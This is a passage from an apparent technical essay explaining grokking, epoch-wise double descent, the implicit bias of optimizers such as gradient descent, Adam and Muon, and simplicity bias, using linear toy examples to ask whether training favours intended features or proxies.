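Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 after changing 30% of the labels to wrong ones. For the first 100 epochs, the largest network learned only the correctly labelled pictures. Then it learned the wrong labels too, and its test loss rose. After about 7,000 epochs, when it fitted the wrong labels well, its test loss started to fall again. The two smaller networks trained for a million epochs and ended up fitting both the right and the wrong labels about as well as the large one, but their test loss did not fall a second time.

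Kubo and colleagues looked for the difference in the networks' internal activity. As training went on, correctly and incorrectly labeled pictures produced increasingly different activity in the later layers, which would let a network memorize the wrong labels without changing how it handles the other pictures. But the middle-sized network separated the two groups about as well as the largest, so the separation can't be the whole explanation.

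Grokking is a more extreme case. A network reaches perfect training accuracy while its test accuracy is still poor, stays like that for a long time, and then starts to get new examples right.

### A network that learned to add

The best-understood example comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, on addition modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After around 10,000 epochs, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

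Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. For some whole number k, it

- places each input a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, by storing the sine and cosine of that angle;
- combines the two inputs, using standard trigonometric identities, into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b;
- gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is the right answer.

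Going past 113 means going round the circle again, so the clock arithmetic needs no extra step. But one value of k isn't enough, because with k = 14, an answer 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer 8 too high scores only 1.4.

Several checks support this description. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its accuracy dropped to chance, but when they removed all the other frequencies instead, its performance improved slightly. They also replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, and the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

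Because the researchers knew the mechanism, they could measure it during training, long before it affected test accuracy. They computed the loss using only the five frequencies, then again with only those frequencies removed. The results divide training into three phases. The network first memorizes its training pairs. Then the circuit for addition (a part of the network's mechanism) gradually forms alongside the memorized answers. In the last phase, which they call cleanup, the memorizing circuit fades.

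Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, after the network has learned to add. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorizing circuit adds noise to the output on new pairs, and the general circuit has to become strong enough to compete with it. While the general circuit is forming, training accuracy stays at 100% and test accuracy stays low, so neither score reflects the change.

### Why training goes on after the score is perfect

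Even after a network classifies every training example correctly, cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the right answers, and it never quite reaches zero. So there is always some pressure to make the output scores larger, which usually means larger weights.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At Nanda and colleagues' settings, a weight that did nothing to reduce the loss would halve about every 700 steps. The networks they trained without any such pressure towards small weights did not grok.

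*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory on these two forces. It calls a circuit efficient if it produces large output scores from small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one, shifting weight to it lowers the sum of the loss and the weight penalty, even though accuracy is already perfect. Grokking also requires the general circuit to be slower to learn. Otherwise, it takes over from the start and generalization isn't delayed.

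They tested this reasoning with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on every input and one correct only on the training inputs, and let training adjust the strength of each. When the general table needed smaller weights but was slower to learn, they got the grokking curve. When it needed larger weights than the other table, test loss never fell. When both tables were equally fast to learn, test loss fell together with training loss.

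In a real network, a circuit that memorizes needs more weight for each additional example, while a circuit that implements a general rule needs the same amount however many examples there are. So there should be a critical dataset size below which memorizing needs less weight than the general rule. Varma and colleagues used this to predict two effects that nobody had reported.

"Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency" predicts two such changes and reports observing both. In ungrokking, a network that has already grokked continues training on a small enough part of its data. Its test accuracy should collapse, even though it gets every remaining example right and sees nothing new. Semi-grokking should happen near the critical dataset size, where the memorizing and generalizing circuits are about equally efficient and the network can end up with a mixture of them. In one such run, test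 accuracy rose late and reached only 83%. Because both effects were predicted before they were tested for, they are better evidence for the theory than a good fit to the original curves would be.

### Grokking for other reasons

Efficiency under weight decay can't be the only cause of grokking. Jeffares and colleagues reproduced two earlier examples, one in which the weights shrink as test error falls and one in which they grow. In both, the late improvement came as the effective number of parameters on new inputs diverged from the number on training inputs, as it did in larger networks. In the first example, a classifier of handwritten digits, the delay also depended on unusually large starting weights. With ordinary starting weights, the classifier generalized in about 100 steps instead of 100,000.

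In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that grokking can happen without a neural network, in linear regression with weight decay. Suppose there are 100 examples and 1,000 features. The training loss changes the weights in only 100 directions, so it leaves the random starting weights in the other 900 unchanged, and these spoil predictions on new inputs. Only weight decay removes them, and the engineer can make it arbitrarily slow. Starting with all weights at zero avoids this delay. Xu and colleagues also found that they could lengthen or eliminate grokking by adjusting the training settings, and their formulas for the delay also described nonlinear networks in experiments.

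*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a simple model that groks without weight decay. Even when the weight on the useful feature is close to its ideal value, leftover weights on irrelevant features can hold test accuracy down, especially near the interpolation threshold. According to the paper, similar learning curves can also have different causes. A late jump in test accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network has replaced memorization with an algorithm.

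Recent work also complicates the explanation for modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the circular features to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of a network succeed because of lucky starting values. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) found no switch from one module to another in experiments on small transformers. The attention layers already mattered most when the network had only memorized, and later training recoded a circuit that was spread across the network. So it is safer to think of the memorizing and general circuits as two contributions to the output than as two separate places in the network.

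Some researchers use the competition between memorizing and generalizing to connect grokking with model size. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tests whether the time each process takes predicts the model size at which grokking begins. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) uses competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits to explain double descent as well as grokking. As that explanation predicts, reducing the number of training pairs in modular addition tended to bring out double descent as the model got larger.

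### Do language models ever get there?

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that double descent and grokking rarely appear outside laboratory experiments. Studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show double descent. One reason may be that engineers regularize their models or stop training early. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* describes the effect as appearing without those measures. The best amount of regularization also removes it from linear regression. Jeffares and van der Schaar found grokking mainly in small algorithmic datasets, and elsewhere mostly when researchers had greatly increased the starting weights.

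Language models are also far from a perfect fit during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. A model trains on most passages about once, so they are new to it when it predicts them, and its training loss is close to a test loss. The loss also can't reach zero, because most sentences can continue in several ways. The exception is passages that appear many times in the data, which models can memorize.

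Kubo and colleagues cite a report of grokking in language model pretraining. This report seems to contradict this, but whether it does depends partly on what counts as grokking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, reserves the word for a long delay between a perfect fit and good generalization, and warns against applying it to every late improvement. A model can get better at some skill late in pretraining without ever fitting its training data perfectly.

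The perfect-fit theory therefore describes pretraining as a whole poorly, but different solutions can still reach the same pretraining loss. As with the language model trained on strings of a's and b's, no matter how low the loss gets, it may not determine how a model behaves on prompts that never occur in training.

Fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained model with a smaller set of examples, is much closer to the setting of Varma and colleagues' theory. A model with billions of parameters can train on a few thousand examples several times and match them all. After that, greater confidence still lowers the cross-entropy loss, and weight decay may still be shrinking the weights, so both forces in the theory can be at work.

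In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. Once every attempt succeeds, the average reward stops changing. Many methods compare each attempt with others at the same task, so if all the attempts earn the same reward, there is nothing left to reinforce. Any further change has to come from something else, such as a penalty for moving away from the original model. A saturated reward therefore doesn't keep changing the model as steadily as cross-entropy does, which makes the analogy with grokking weaker here.

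Jeffares and van der Schaar cite work in which resistance to adversarial inputs, or performance outside the training domain, kept improving after ordinary validation performance had levelled off. We can't infer from the small-network experiments how often this happens in fine-tuned language models, or whether the change is usually for the better. An engineer could check a particular model by saving one copy when its training score stops improving and another much later, then comparing the two on inputs unlike the training examples.

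## Which of the perfect solutions does the optimizer choose?

The optimizer is the rule by which training changes a model's parameters. In the earlier model with two weights, every point on the line w1 + 2·w2 = 1 is a perfect fit. But an optimizer follows a definite path from its starting weights, so it ends at a particular point on that line. An optimizer's tendency to reach some perfect fits and not others, without any instruction to do so, is its implicit bias. In linear models, we can often calculate this bias exactly.

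### Why gradient descent finds the smallest weights

Gradient descent, the basic training method, changes each weight in proportion to how strongly that weight affects the loss. In a linear model with squared error, each example's contribution to a step is its input multiplied by the model's error on it:

new weights = old weights − (step size) × (sum over examples of error × input).

If the weights start at zero, they are always a sum of multiples of the training inputs. The set of all such sums is called the span of the inputs.

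Only one perfect fit lies in the span. Suppose u and v are both perfect fits in it. They make the same prediction on every training input, so their difference, u − v, is perpendicular to every training input. But u − v is also a sum of multiples of those inputs, so it is perpendicular to itself. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to itself, so u and v are the same.

This fit, u, is also the minimum-norm solution. Any other perfect fit is u + d, where d is perpendicular to every training input and therefore to u. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of u and d, so it is longer than u. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives this argument and also applies it to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small batch of examples.

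In the running example, every training input is a multiple of (1, 2), so the weights are always c·(1, 2) for some number c. A perfect fit requires c + 4c = 1, so gradient descent ends at (0.2, 0.4). On the input (1, 0), where the correct answer is 1, this model predicts 0.2. It uses both features, but on training inputs the proxy supplies 80% of its output.

### Other optimizers reach other solutions

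Sign-based descent moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to decide whether each weight goes up or down. Here both weights rise together from zero to (1/3, 1/3). *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) proves that, with one training example, this method finds the perfect fit whose largest weight is as small as possible.

Adam, one of the most widely used optimizers for large networks, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so large and small gradients produce steps of similar size. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) proves a result which implies that, in the running example, Adam and two related methods, AdaGrad and RMSProp, also go from zero to (1/3, 1/3).

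Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step. The gradient for the proxy's weight is always twice the gradient for w1, so this method never changes w1 and ends at (0, 0.5), which uses only the proxy.

| Solution | Weights | Prediction on (1, 0) | What is smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | Sum of squared weights |
| Sign-based descent, Adam | (1/3, 1/3) | 0.33 | Largest weight |
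| Coordinate descent | (0, 0.5) | 0 | Sum of absolute weights |
| Intended | (1, 0) | 1 | None of these |

None of the methods finds the intended solution, which is larger than the other three by all three measures.

The choice of optimizer can also affect accuracy on new data from the training distribution. Wilson and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which the first feature equals the label, 1 or −1, and the next two features always equal 1. Each training example also has features that no other example shares, one if its label is 1 and five if it is −1. Gradient descent and the adaptive methods (Adam and its relatives) both fit the training data perfectly. The adaptive methods give every feature they use a weight of the same size, so the output on a new example is proportional to the label plus 2. This is positive for both labels, so the model always predicts 1. Gradient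 descent puts most of its weight on the first feature and classifies every new example correctly.

Gradient descent generalizes better than adaptive methods in some cases and worse in others. Wilson and colleagues found that it did better on held-out data in four deep learning tasks, but *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems* (2018) gives examples in which adaptive methods reach a solution other than the minimum-norm one and do better on new data.

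### The scale of a feature and the starting point

If an engineer halves the scale of the proxy feature, for instance by changing its units, training inputs have the form (s, s) and gradient descent ends at the weights (0.5, 0.5). The prediction on (1, 0) rises from 0.2 to 0.5, although the data contain the same information.

More generally, if the proxy is k times the intended feature, gradient descent predicts 1/(1 + k²) on (1, 0) and sign-based descent predicts 1/(1 + k). Coordinate descent predicts 0 if k is above 1 and 1 if k is below 1, so it changes from the worst of the three methods to the best as k drops below 1. For k = 0.1, the three predictions are 0.99, 0.91 and 1. All three methods rely more on features that change the output a lot for a small change in weight, which helps only if the intended feature is the larger one.

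The solution also depends on the starting weights. If training starts at the intended solution, (1, 0), the training error is already zero, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues give the general rule for regression in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018). If gradient descent reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one closest to the starting weights, whatever the step size or batch size.

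In the running example, every step is a multiple of (1, 2), so the quantity 2·w1 − w2 never changes during training. It equals 2 at the intended solution, (1, 0), and 0 at the origin. Gradient descent therefore reaches (1, 0) from (2, 2), where the quantity is also 2, but not from the origin. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) shows that a suitable starting point can lead to any perfect fit, so the starting point can matter as much as the optimizer.

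Weight decay removes this dependence. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), adding a small penalty on squared weights takes gradient descent close to the minimum-norm solution from any starting point. If the model starts with weights (1, 0), weight decay slowly moves them towards (0.2, 0.4). The training error stays close to zero throughout, while the prediction on the input (1, 0) falls from 1 to about 0.2.

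### Classification and the largest margin

The usual classification loss never reaches zero, so a classifier's weights keep growing. Their direction can still converge, and in a linear classifier only the direction affects the answers.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that when some linear boundary classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent finds the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training example. This holds for any starting weights, provided the steps are small enough.

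To see why, take a loss of e^(−score) for each example, where the score is the model's output, with its sign set so that correct answers are positive. As the weights grow, so do the scores, and the examples with the lowest scores come to dominate the gradient. An example with a score of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one of the same size with a score of 20. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary still affect its direction, and the updates turn it to increase its distance from them. The starting weights stop mattering because they stay the same size while the sum of the updates keeps growing.

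The weights turn toward the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. After t steps, their length is about log t and, for almost all datasets, their direction differs from the maximum-margin direction by about 1/log t. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss drops by a factor of about a thousand, while the gap in direction only halves. Halving the gap again would take until step 10¹².

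Training can move a model away from the intended solution even if it starts there. Suppose a classifier has one training input, (1, 2), with a positive label, and the designers want it to answer "positive" whenever x1 is above zero. It starts at the intended weights, (1, 0). Training adds multiples of (1, 2), so the weights become (1 + c, 2c), where c grows as training continues. On the distinguishing input (4, −3), the right answer is "positive", but the model's output is 4 − 2c, which is negative once c exceeds 2.

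With a step size of 0.1, that takes about 120,000 steps. After 1,000 steps, c is only about 1.04 and the answer is still right. By the time the answer changes, the training loss has fallen from 0.37 to 0.00002. Training accuracy is 100% before the first step and stays there throughout.

Held-out loss can also mislead during this turn. Soudry and colleagues point out that it can rise while the classifier is improving, because growing weights make the remaining mistakes more confident.

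Gunasekar and colleagues extended the result to methods that take the steepest step under some other measure of length. For these methods, classification is simpler than regression because each one approaches the largest margin under its own measure, wherever it starts. In the example above, sign-based descent approaches the direction (1, 1) and eventually classifies (4, −3) correctly, while gradient descent and coordinate descent misclassify it.

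### What carries over to deep networks

The maximum-margin theorem has a weaker counterpart for homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying every parameter by the same positive number α multiplies the output by α^L, for some fixed L. A simple network without bias terms (constants added inside the layers) is homogeneous, with L equal to its number of layers.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) summarizes the earlier results for gradient descent. Once a homogeneous network classifies its training data correctly, the direction of its parameters converges to a stationary point of the margin-maximization problem, where no small change gives a first-order improvement. In a linear classifier, the only such point is the maximum. A deep network can have many, with different margins, so the theorem narrows down the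 possible solutions without determining which one gradient descent reaches.

Gronich and Vardi proved similar results for Adam and for Muon, a newer optimizer that labs use for language models. Muon rescales the gradient for each layer's weight matrix so that each step moves equally far in all of the gradient's main directions. Adam tends towards a large margin relative to the network's largest single weight, while Muon tends towards one relative to the most that any layer can stretch its input (the largest spectral norm among the layers).

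They tested this on networks with one hidden layer that learned to tell even from odd digits in 2,048 handwritten images. Gradient descent got the largest margin when the weights were measured by their Euclidean length, and Muon did when they were measured by the spectral norm. When they were measured by the largest single weight, Adam and a sign-based method did best, with the sign-based method slightly ahead.

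The theorems assume that step sizes shrink over time and that the direction of the parameters settles. They also assume a smooth network, which excludes the common ReLU activation, although the experiments with ReLU followed the same pattern. Most language models aren't homogeneous, so the theorems don't apply to them directly.

Small details of an optimizer can also change its implicit bias. Computing Muon's update exactly takes a lot of computation, so engineers approximate it with a fixed number of matrix multiplications. They usually first divide the gradient by its norm plus a constant of about 10⁻⁷, which prevents division by zero. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that this practical version eventually finds the same direction as gradient descent in linear classification. Near the end of training, the gradient's norm is much smaller than the constant,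 so dividing by their sum is almost the same as dividing by the constant alone, and each step becomes an ordinary gradient step.

Wu and colleagues give an example with a two-by-two weight matrix and one training input, a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent makes the first diagonal weight twice the second, and exact Muon makes them equal. Practical Muon also gives a ratio of 2. If the constant is set to zero but the approximation is kept, the ratio is between 0.56 and 0.75, which matches neither gradient descent nor exact Muon.

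These results apply to the limit of endless training. The constant has little effect until the gradient gets close to 10⁻⁷, so Gronich and Vardi leave it out of their analysis of Adam. In an earlier analysis that included the constant, Adam also favours gradient descent's margin. When a real model's training stopped therefore partly determines which theorem describes it better.

### Why one penalty is not enough

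Gunasekar and colleagues showed that, even in linear regression, many optimizers do not simply find the perfect fit with the smallest value of some penalty, such as the sum of squared weights. If they did, we could predict the solution without following the training run. In one case with two examples and three weights, the solution depended on the step size. Even with infinitely small steps, it was not the smallest perfect fit by the measure of length that defined the method. They also found that AdaGrad's solution in classification still depends on the starting conditions and step size.

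Depth has a similar effect. Suppose each weight in the running example is the square of a parameter, w1 = u1² and w2 = u2², and gradient descent adjusts u1 and u2 in very small steps. The model can still reach both the intended and the proxy solution. But the gradient for each parameter is now proportional to the parameter itself, so weights that are already large grow faster. If both weights start at 0.0001, training ends at about (0.007, 0.4965), which is close to the pure proxy solution. If both weights start at 1, it ends at (0.5, 0.25). The prediction on (1, 0) is 0.007 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

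Step size also affects which solution the optimizer reaches. Gunasekar and colleagues studied an optimizer that multiplies each weight's gradient by the weight's current value, using a single example with input (1, 2) and label 1, as in the running example. Starting from (1, 1), very small steps lead to (0.5, 0.25). But a single step of size 0.1 leads to (0.6, 0.2), which also fits the example perfectly, so training stops there.

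In larger networks, the size of the starting weights can change how training works. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, explain that with large starting weights, a network can fit the data while its parameters hardly move, so it learns few new features. With very small starting weights, the neurons first turn towards a few shared directions and only then grow. This produces a simpler network, but Boursier and Flammarion give an example in which training never reaches a perfect fit, however many neurons there are, because these few directions are not enough. They also report that, for nonlinear networks trained on regression, researchers have worked out the implicit bias only for particular kinds of data.

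Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that engineers should choose optimizers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed. That is a reasonable aim, but engineers would need to know which kind of solution they want and which optimizer favours it. For large networks, they can't yet use theory to work out which optimizer that is.

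### What gradient noise adds

In linear regression, gradient descent and SGD reach the same solution when both start from zero. But in deep networks, the randomness of SGD's small batches can move the parameters from one solution to another.

The simplest example is a network with one weight in each of two layers, which outputs a·b·x. If the right output is x, any pair with a·b = 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). With infinitely small steps, the imbalance a² − b² never changes, so weights that start out unequal in size stay unequal. A step of finite size η multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²g², where g is the slope of the loss with respect to a·b.

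When each step uses the full dataset, g goes to zero as the model fits the data, and the imbalance stops shrinking. But if the labels are noisy and each batch contains different examples, each batch pulls the product a little up or down, so g keeps fluctuating and the imbalance keeps shrinking. Averaging over a larger batch makes the fluctuations smaller, so the effect of each step is proportional to η² divided by the batch size.

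In this small network, the parameters change but the function stays the same. In *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) trained several larger networks from the same starting weights on a function that depends on only some of the inputs. All reached a similar loss. Training with small batches shrank the first-layer weights on the irrelevant inputs to almost zero, while training on the full dataset at every step left them much larger. Much of the shrinking happened after the loss had levelled off.

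Noise has less effect once a model fits every example exactly, because every batch then has a gradient of zero. Beneventano and colleagues' argument relies on something that keeps the parameters moving, such as conflicting labels or steps large enough to make training unstable. With the usual loss for classification, the gradient never reaches zero, but it can become very small.

A model also cannot learn from noise about differences that are missing from the data. In pictures of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are blank in every training example, so they contribute nothing to any batch's gradient. Beneventano and colleagues note that only weight decay removes the random starting weights on such inputs, as in the linear model that groks. A network trained without weight decay could therefore respond unpredictably to a picture with a mark in the corner. Similarly, every batch in the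 original linear model moves the weights along (1, 2), so noise would not move them from (0.2, 0.4) to the intended solution.

### Do deep networks forget where they started?

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much the starting weights affect a trained network. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 after multiplying the random starting weights by 25 scales, from 0.1 to 2.5. For each scale, they trained ten networks and averaged their test accuracy. They said the network "remembered" its initialization if these averages differed a lot between scales.

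With SGD, small steps and batches of 128, a nine-layer network got more than 99.5% of the training pictures right at every initialization scale. But its test accuracy was 85.0% at the smallest scale and 58.6% at the largest. Under the same conditions, test accuracy depended much less on the initialization scale with other optimizers. It differed by 4.3 percentage points between the best and worst scales with Adam, and by 4.0 with Muon.

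Das and colleagues extended SGD's training from 300 to 5,000 passes over the data, but the gap of about 26 points hardly changed. With steps ten times as large and strong weight decay, it fell to 0.3 points. The gap disappeared under a well-tuned standard recipe that used even larger steps, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the pictures, and test accuracy rose to 94.2%.

To explain this, Das and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on three quantities rather than on the number of passes:

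- for SGD, the number of steps times the squared step size, divided by the batch size;
- for weight decay, the number of steps times the step size times the strength of the decay;
- for Adam and similar methods, the number of steps times the step size.

The quantity for SGD matches the noise effect in the two-layer example. In the run of 5,000 passes, the quantity reached only about 0.012. With steps ten times as large and batches of 16, it reached about 4.7 in 300 passes, and the gap between scales was 9.7 points instead of 22.8. The formulas come from simpler models, and Das and colleagues offer them as a guide rather than a theorem about deep networks.

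The study tested one family of networks on one image dataset and varied only the overall scale of the starting weights. Networks that reach the same test accuracy from every starting scale may still differ on other data, as the speech-recognition models of Ginjala and colleagues did, so equal accuracy is not evidence that training always finds the same solution.

### Models that start from pretraining

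Fine-tuning starts from the weights that pretraining produced, not from random ones, and those weights already give the model most of its abilities. Das and colleagues did not test this case, which they name as one of the most important to study next, but their formulas suggest that a short fine-tuning run erases little of what was there at the start.

For example, over 1,000 steps of Adam at a step size of 0.00001, the step sizes add up to 0.01. In Das and colleagues' Adam runs with batches of 128, the total was roughly 50, allowing for the decline in step size during training. The two totals aren't strictly comparable, because the networks and the sizes of their weights differ, but a factor of 5,000 leaves a large margin for error. Weight decay at a typical strength of 0.1 would also have little effect, shrinking a weight by about 0.1% over the 1,000 steps.

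The linear model shows how pretraining could affect the objective that a fine-tuned model ends up with. If pretraining has produced either the intended weights, (1, 0), or the proxy weights, (0, 0.5), fine-tuning on the ambiguous data doesn't change them. If it has produced (0.6, 0), which uses the right feature too weakly, gradient descent ends at (0.68, 0.16), and the model predicts 0.68 on the input (1, 0). All three models have a perfect fine-tuning score and differ only because of their pretraining.

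Pretraining also affects the scale of the features that a deep network's earlier layers pass to later ones, making some much stronger than others. If the linear calculation roughly holds for deep networks, fine-tuning will rely mostly on whichever strong features fit the new examples, whether or not they are the intended ones. For a real language model, this is only a hypothesis, since no theorem identifies the solution that fine-tuning reaches. An engineer could test it by fine-tuning different pretrained models on the same ambiguous examples with the same optimizer, then comparing their answers on inputs where the possible solutions disagree.

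## Does a preference for simple solutions favour the intended one?

The theory of optimizers mostly describes the biases of one training method at a time. Many researchers think these biases amount to a general simplicity bias, a tendency for training to find solutions that fit the training data perfectly and are simple by some stated measure. They use it to explain why large networks predict new data well. If the intended solution were usually the simplest one that fits, the same bias would lead training to it.

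### The case for simplicity

Andrew Gordon Wilson's general recipe in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* is to combine a model flexible enough to fit almost anything with a preference for the simpler solutions that fit. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the model in a fixed programming language. Nobody can compute this length in general, but the size of a compressed file of the model gives an upper limit.

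A theorem turns file size into a guarantee. Suppose a model makes no errors on n training examples and compresses to C bits, in a format chosen before anyone looked at the data. With 95% confidence, its true error rate on the training distribution is at most

√((0.69·C + 2·ln C + 3) / 2n).

For 50,000 examples and a model compressed to 1,000 bytes, the limit on error is about 24%. This limit depends on how far the model compresses, not on how many parameters it has. Wilson cites a limit of 16.6% for a network with millions of parameters trained on CIFAR-10.

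This bound also handles the random-label experiment, where bounds based on the size of the model class fail. Writing down 50,000 random labels in ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, so the file for a model that has memorized them can't be much smaller than that. At that size the limit exceeds 100%, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

A model can be both accurate and compressible only if the task has a simple solution. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real tasks usually do. At most about one in 500,000 random bit strings has a description 20 bits shorter than the string itself. If every way of labelling the data were equally likely, any learning method would average 50% accuracy on unseen examples in a two-category problem. But the labels of real datasets compress well, even when the compressor is a vision network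 and the data are tables of airline delays rearranged as images. Goldblum and colleagues also found that the language model GPT-3 gave far higher probability to number sequences that came from short formulas. Untrained language models with random weights had the same bias.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) weakened networks' bias towards simple functions to test whether that bias causes good prediction. Each function the networks learned had seven yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer, so a row of 128 answers describes it completely. The researchers measured how repetitive each row was using Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is related to file compression. The networks fitted 64 of the answers perfectly and then predicted the other 64. Networks with larger random starting weights had a weaker bias towards simple functions and predicted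 much worse when the target was simple. When the target was very complex, all the networks did badly. The bias can also be too strong, since the function that the strongly biased networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target.

This is good evidence that simplicity bias helps on new data from the training distribution, but not that it favours the intended solution. A program that detects grass might well compress to a smaller file than one that detects cows. If both fit the training pictures, the theorem's guarantee is stronger for the grass detector. That guarantee is correct because it only covers pictures from the same source as the training pictures.

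### Simple classes and simple models

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the philosophers Tom Sterkenburg, Daniel Herrmann and Jan-Willem Romeijn object to the explanation itself. The classical bounds also favour simplicity, but in them simplicity is a property of a whole class of models, which must have a limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels.

The individual models can be as complicated as you like. Suppose someone picks ten enormous programs before seeing any data, and one of them gets 1,000 examples right. The chance that any program with an error rate of 1% or more would do this is below 0.05%, because there were only ten candidates. By contrast, the class of curves sin(αx) has infinite capacity even though it has only one adjustable number, α, because the curves can match arbitrary labels on any number of suitably chosen points.

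The newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the one model that training finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to good prediction as robustly as the classical bounds connect capacity to it. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the task look like an established principle.

They reply that the compression theorem gives a strong guarantee only when the models that fit the data happen to compress well in the chosen format, which is again an assumption about the task. That seems right as a point about explanation. The theorem works because there are few short files, much as there were only ten programs above, and it holds regardless of why a particular file is small. An engineer can therefore use it to certify a finished model, but it doesn't explain why training on real data produces small files.

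### Simplicity depends on the language

The length of a description also depends on the language. The classic example is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore both fit the evidence perfectly, but the second implies that any emerald not examined before the date is blue.

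Whether the "grue" hypothesis is more complicated than the "green" one depends on which words a language treats as basic. In English, the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But if a language's basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (the same as "grue" with the colours swapped), its speakers would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen". We can't tell from the emeralds examined so far which language to use.

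The linear model with two weights has the same problem. In training, x2 is always twice x1, and the right answer is x1. An engineer can rewrite the two inputs in other ways without losing any information, and the minimum-norm solution changes each time:

| Inputs given to the model | What the minimum-norm solution computes | Prediction on x1 = 1, x2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0.2·x1 + 0.4·x2 | 0.2 |
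| x1 and x2 − 2·x1 | x1 | 1 |
| x2/2 and x1 − x2/2 | x2/2 | 0 |

The simplest solution is the intended one in the second row and the pure proxy in the third. Gradient descent from zero finds the simplest solution in both cases, but the engineer's choice of inputs determines which solution that is. To choose the second row's inputs deliberately, the engineer would already have to know that x1 is the feature that matters.

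The choice of programming language affects a solution's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This difference hardly matters for very long descriptions, but the descriptions of two solutions to the same task may differ in length by less than that, and then which solution is simpler depends on the language.

### Why would the simple solution be the right one?

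Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify a bias towards simplicity. One is to assume that the world is simple. They think that this is a very strong claim about reality, and that the success of machine learning can't both support it and be explained by it.

Another argument is that people make the data simple. They decide what to record, how to sort it and which labels to use, and this may leave simple patterns for a model to find. This argument is less convincing for text from the internet, which people hardly process before training. In the cow example, it counts against the intended solution, because the pictures people usually take and collect show most cows on grass, and that simple pattern is the proxy.

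A more modest approach is to study one domain at a time. Photographs, for example, have particular statistical regularities, and researchers can check whether a network's bias matches them. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work finding that the bias of standard ReLU networks suits images but not some other tasks, such as learning from tables. This approach is probably the most promising of the three, but it would not provide a general principle. Researchers would also have to show that the bias suits the intended objective as well as the images.

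### When the simplest feature is the proxy

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, gave an early demonstration that simplicity bias can do harm. They made images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. One category always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to classify nearly every image, and a network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% right. But four standard image networks trained on the combined images used only the digits. Shuffling the photographs between images had no effect on their answers, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

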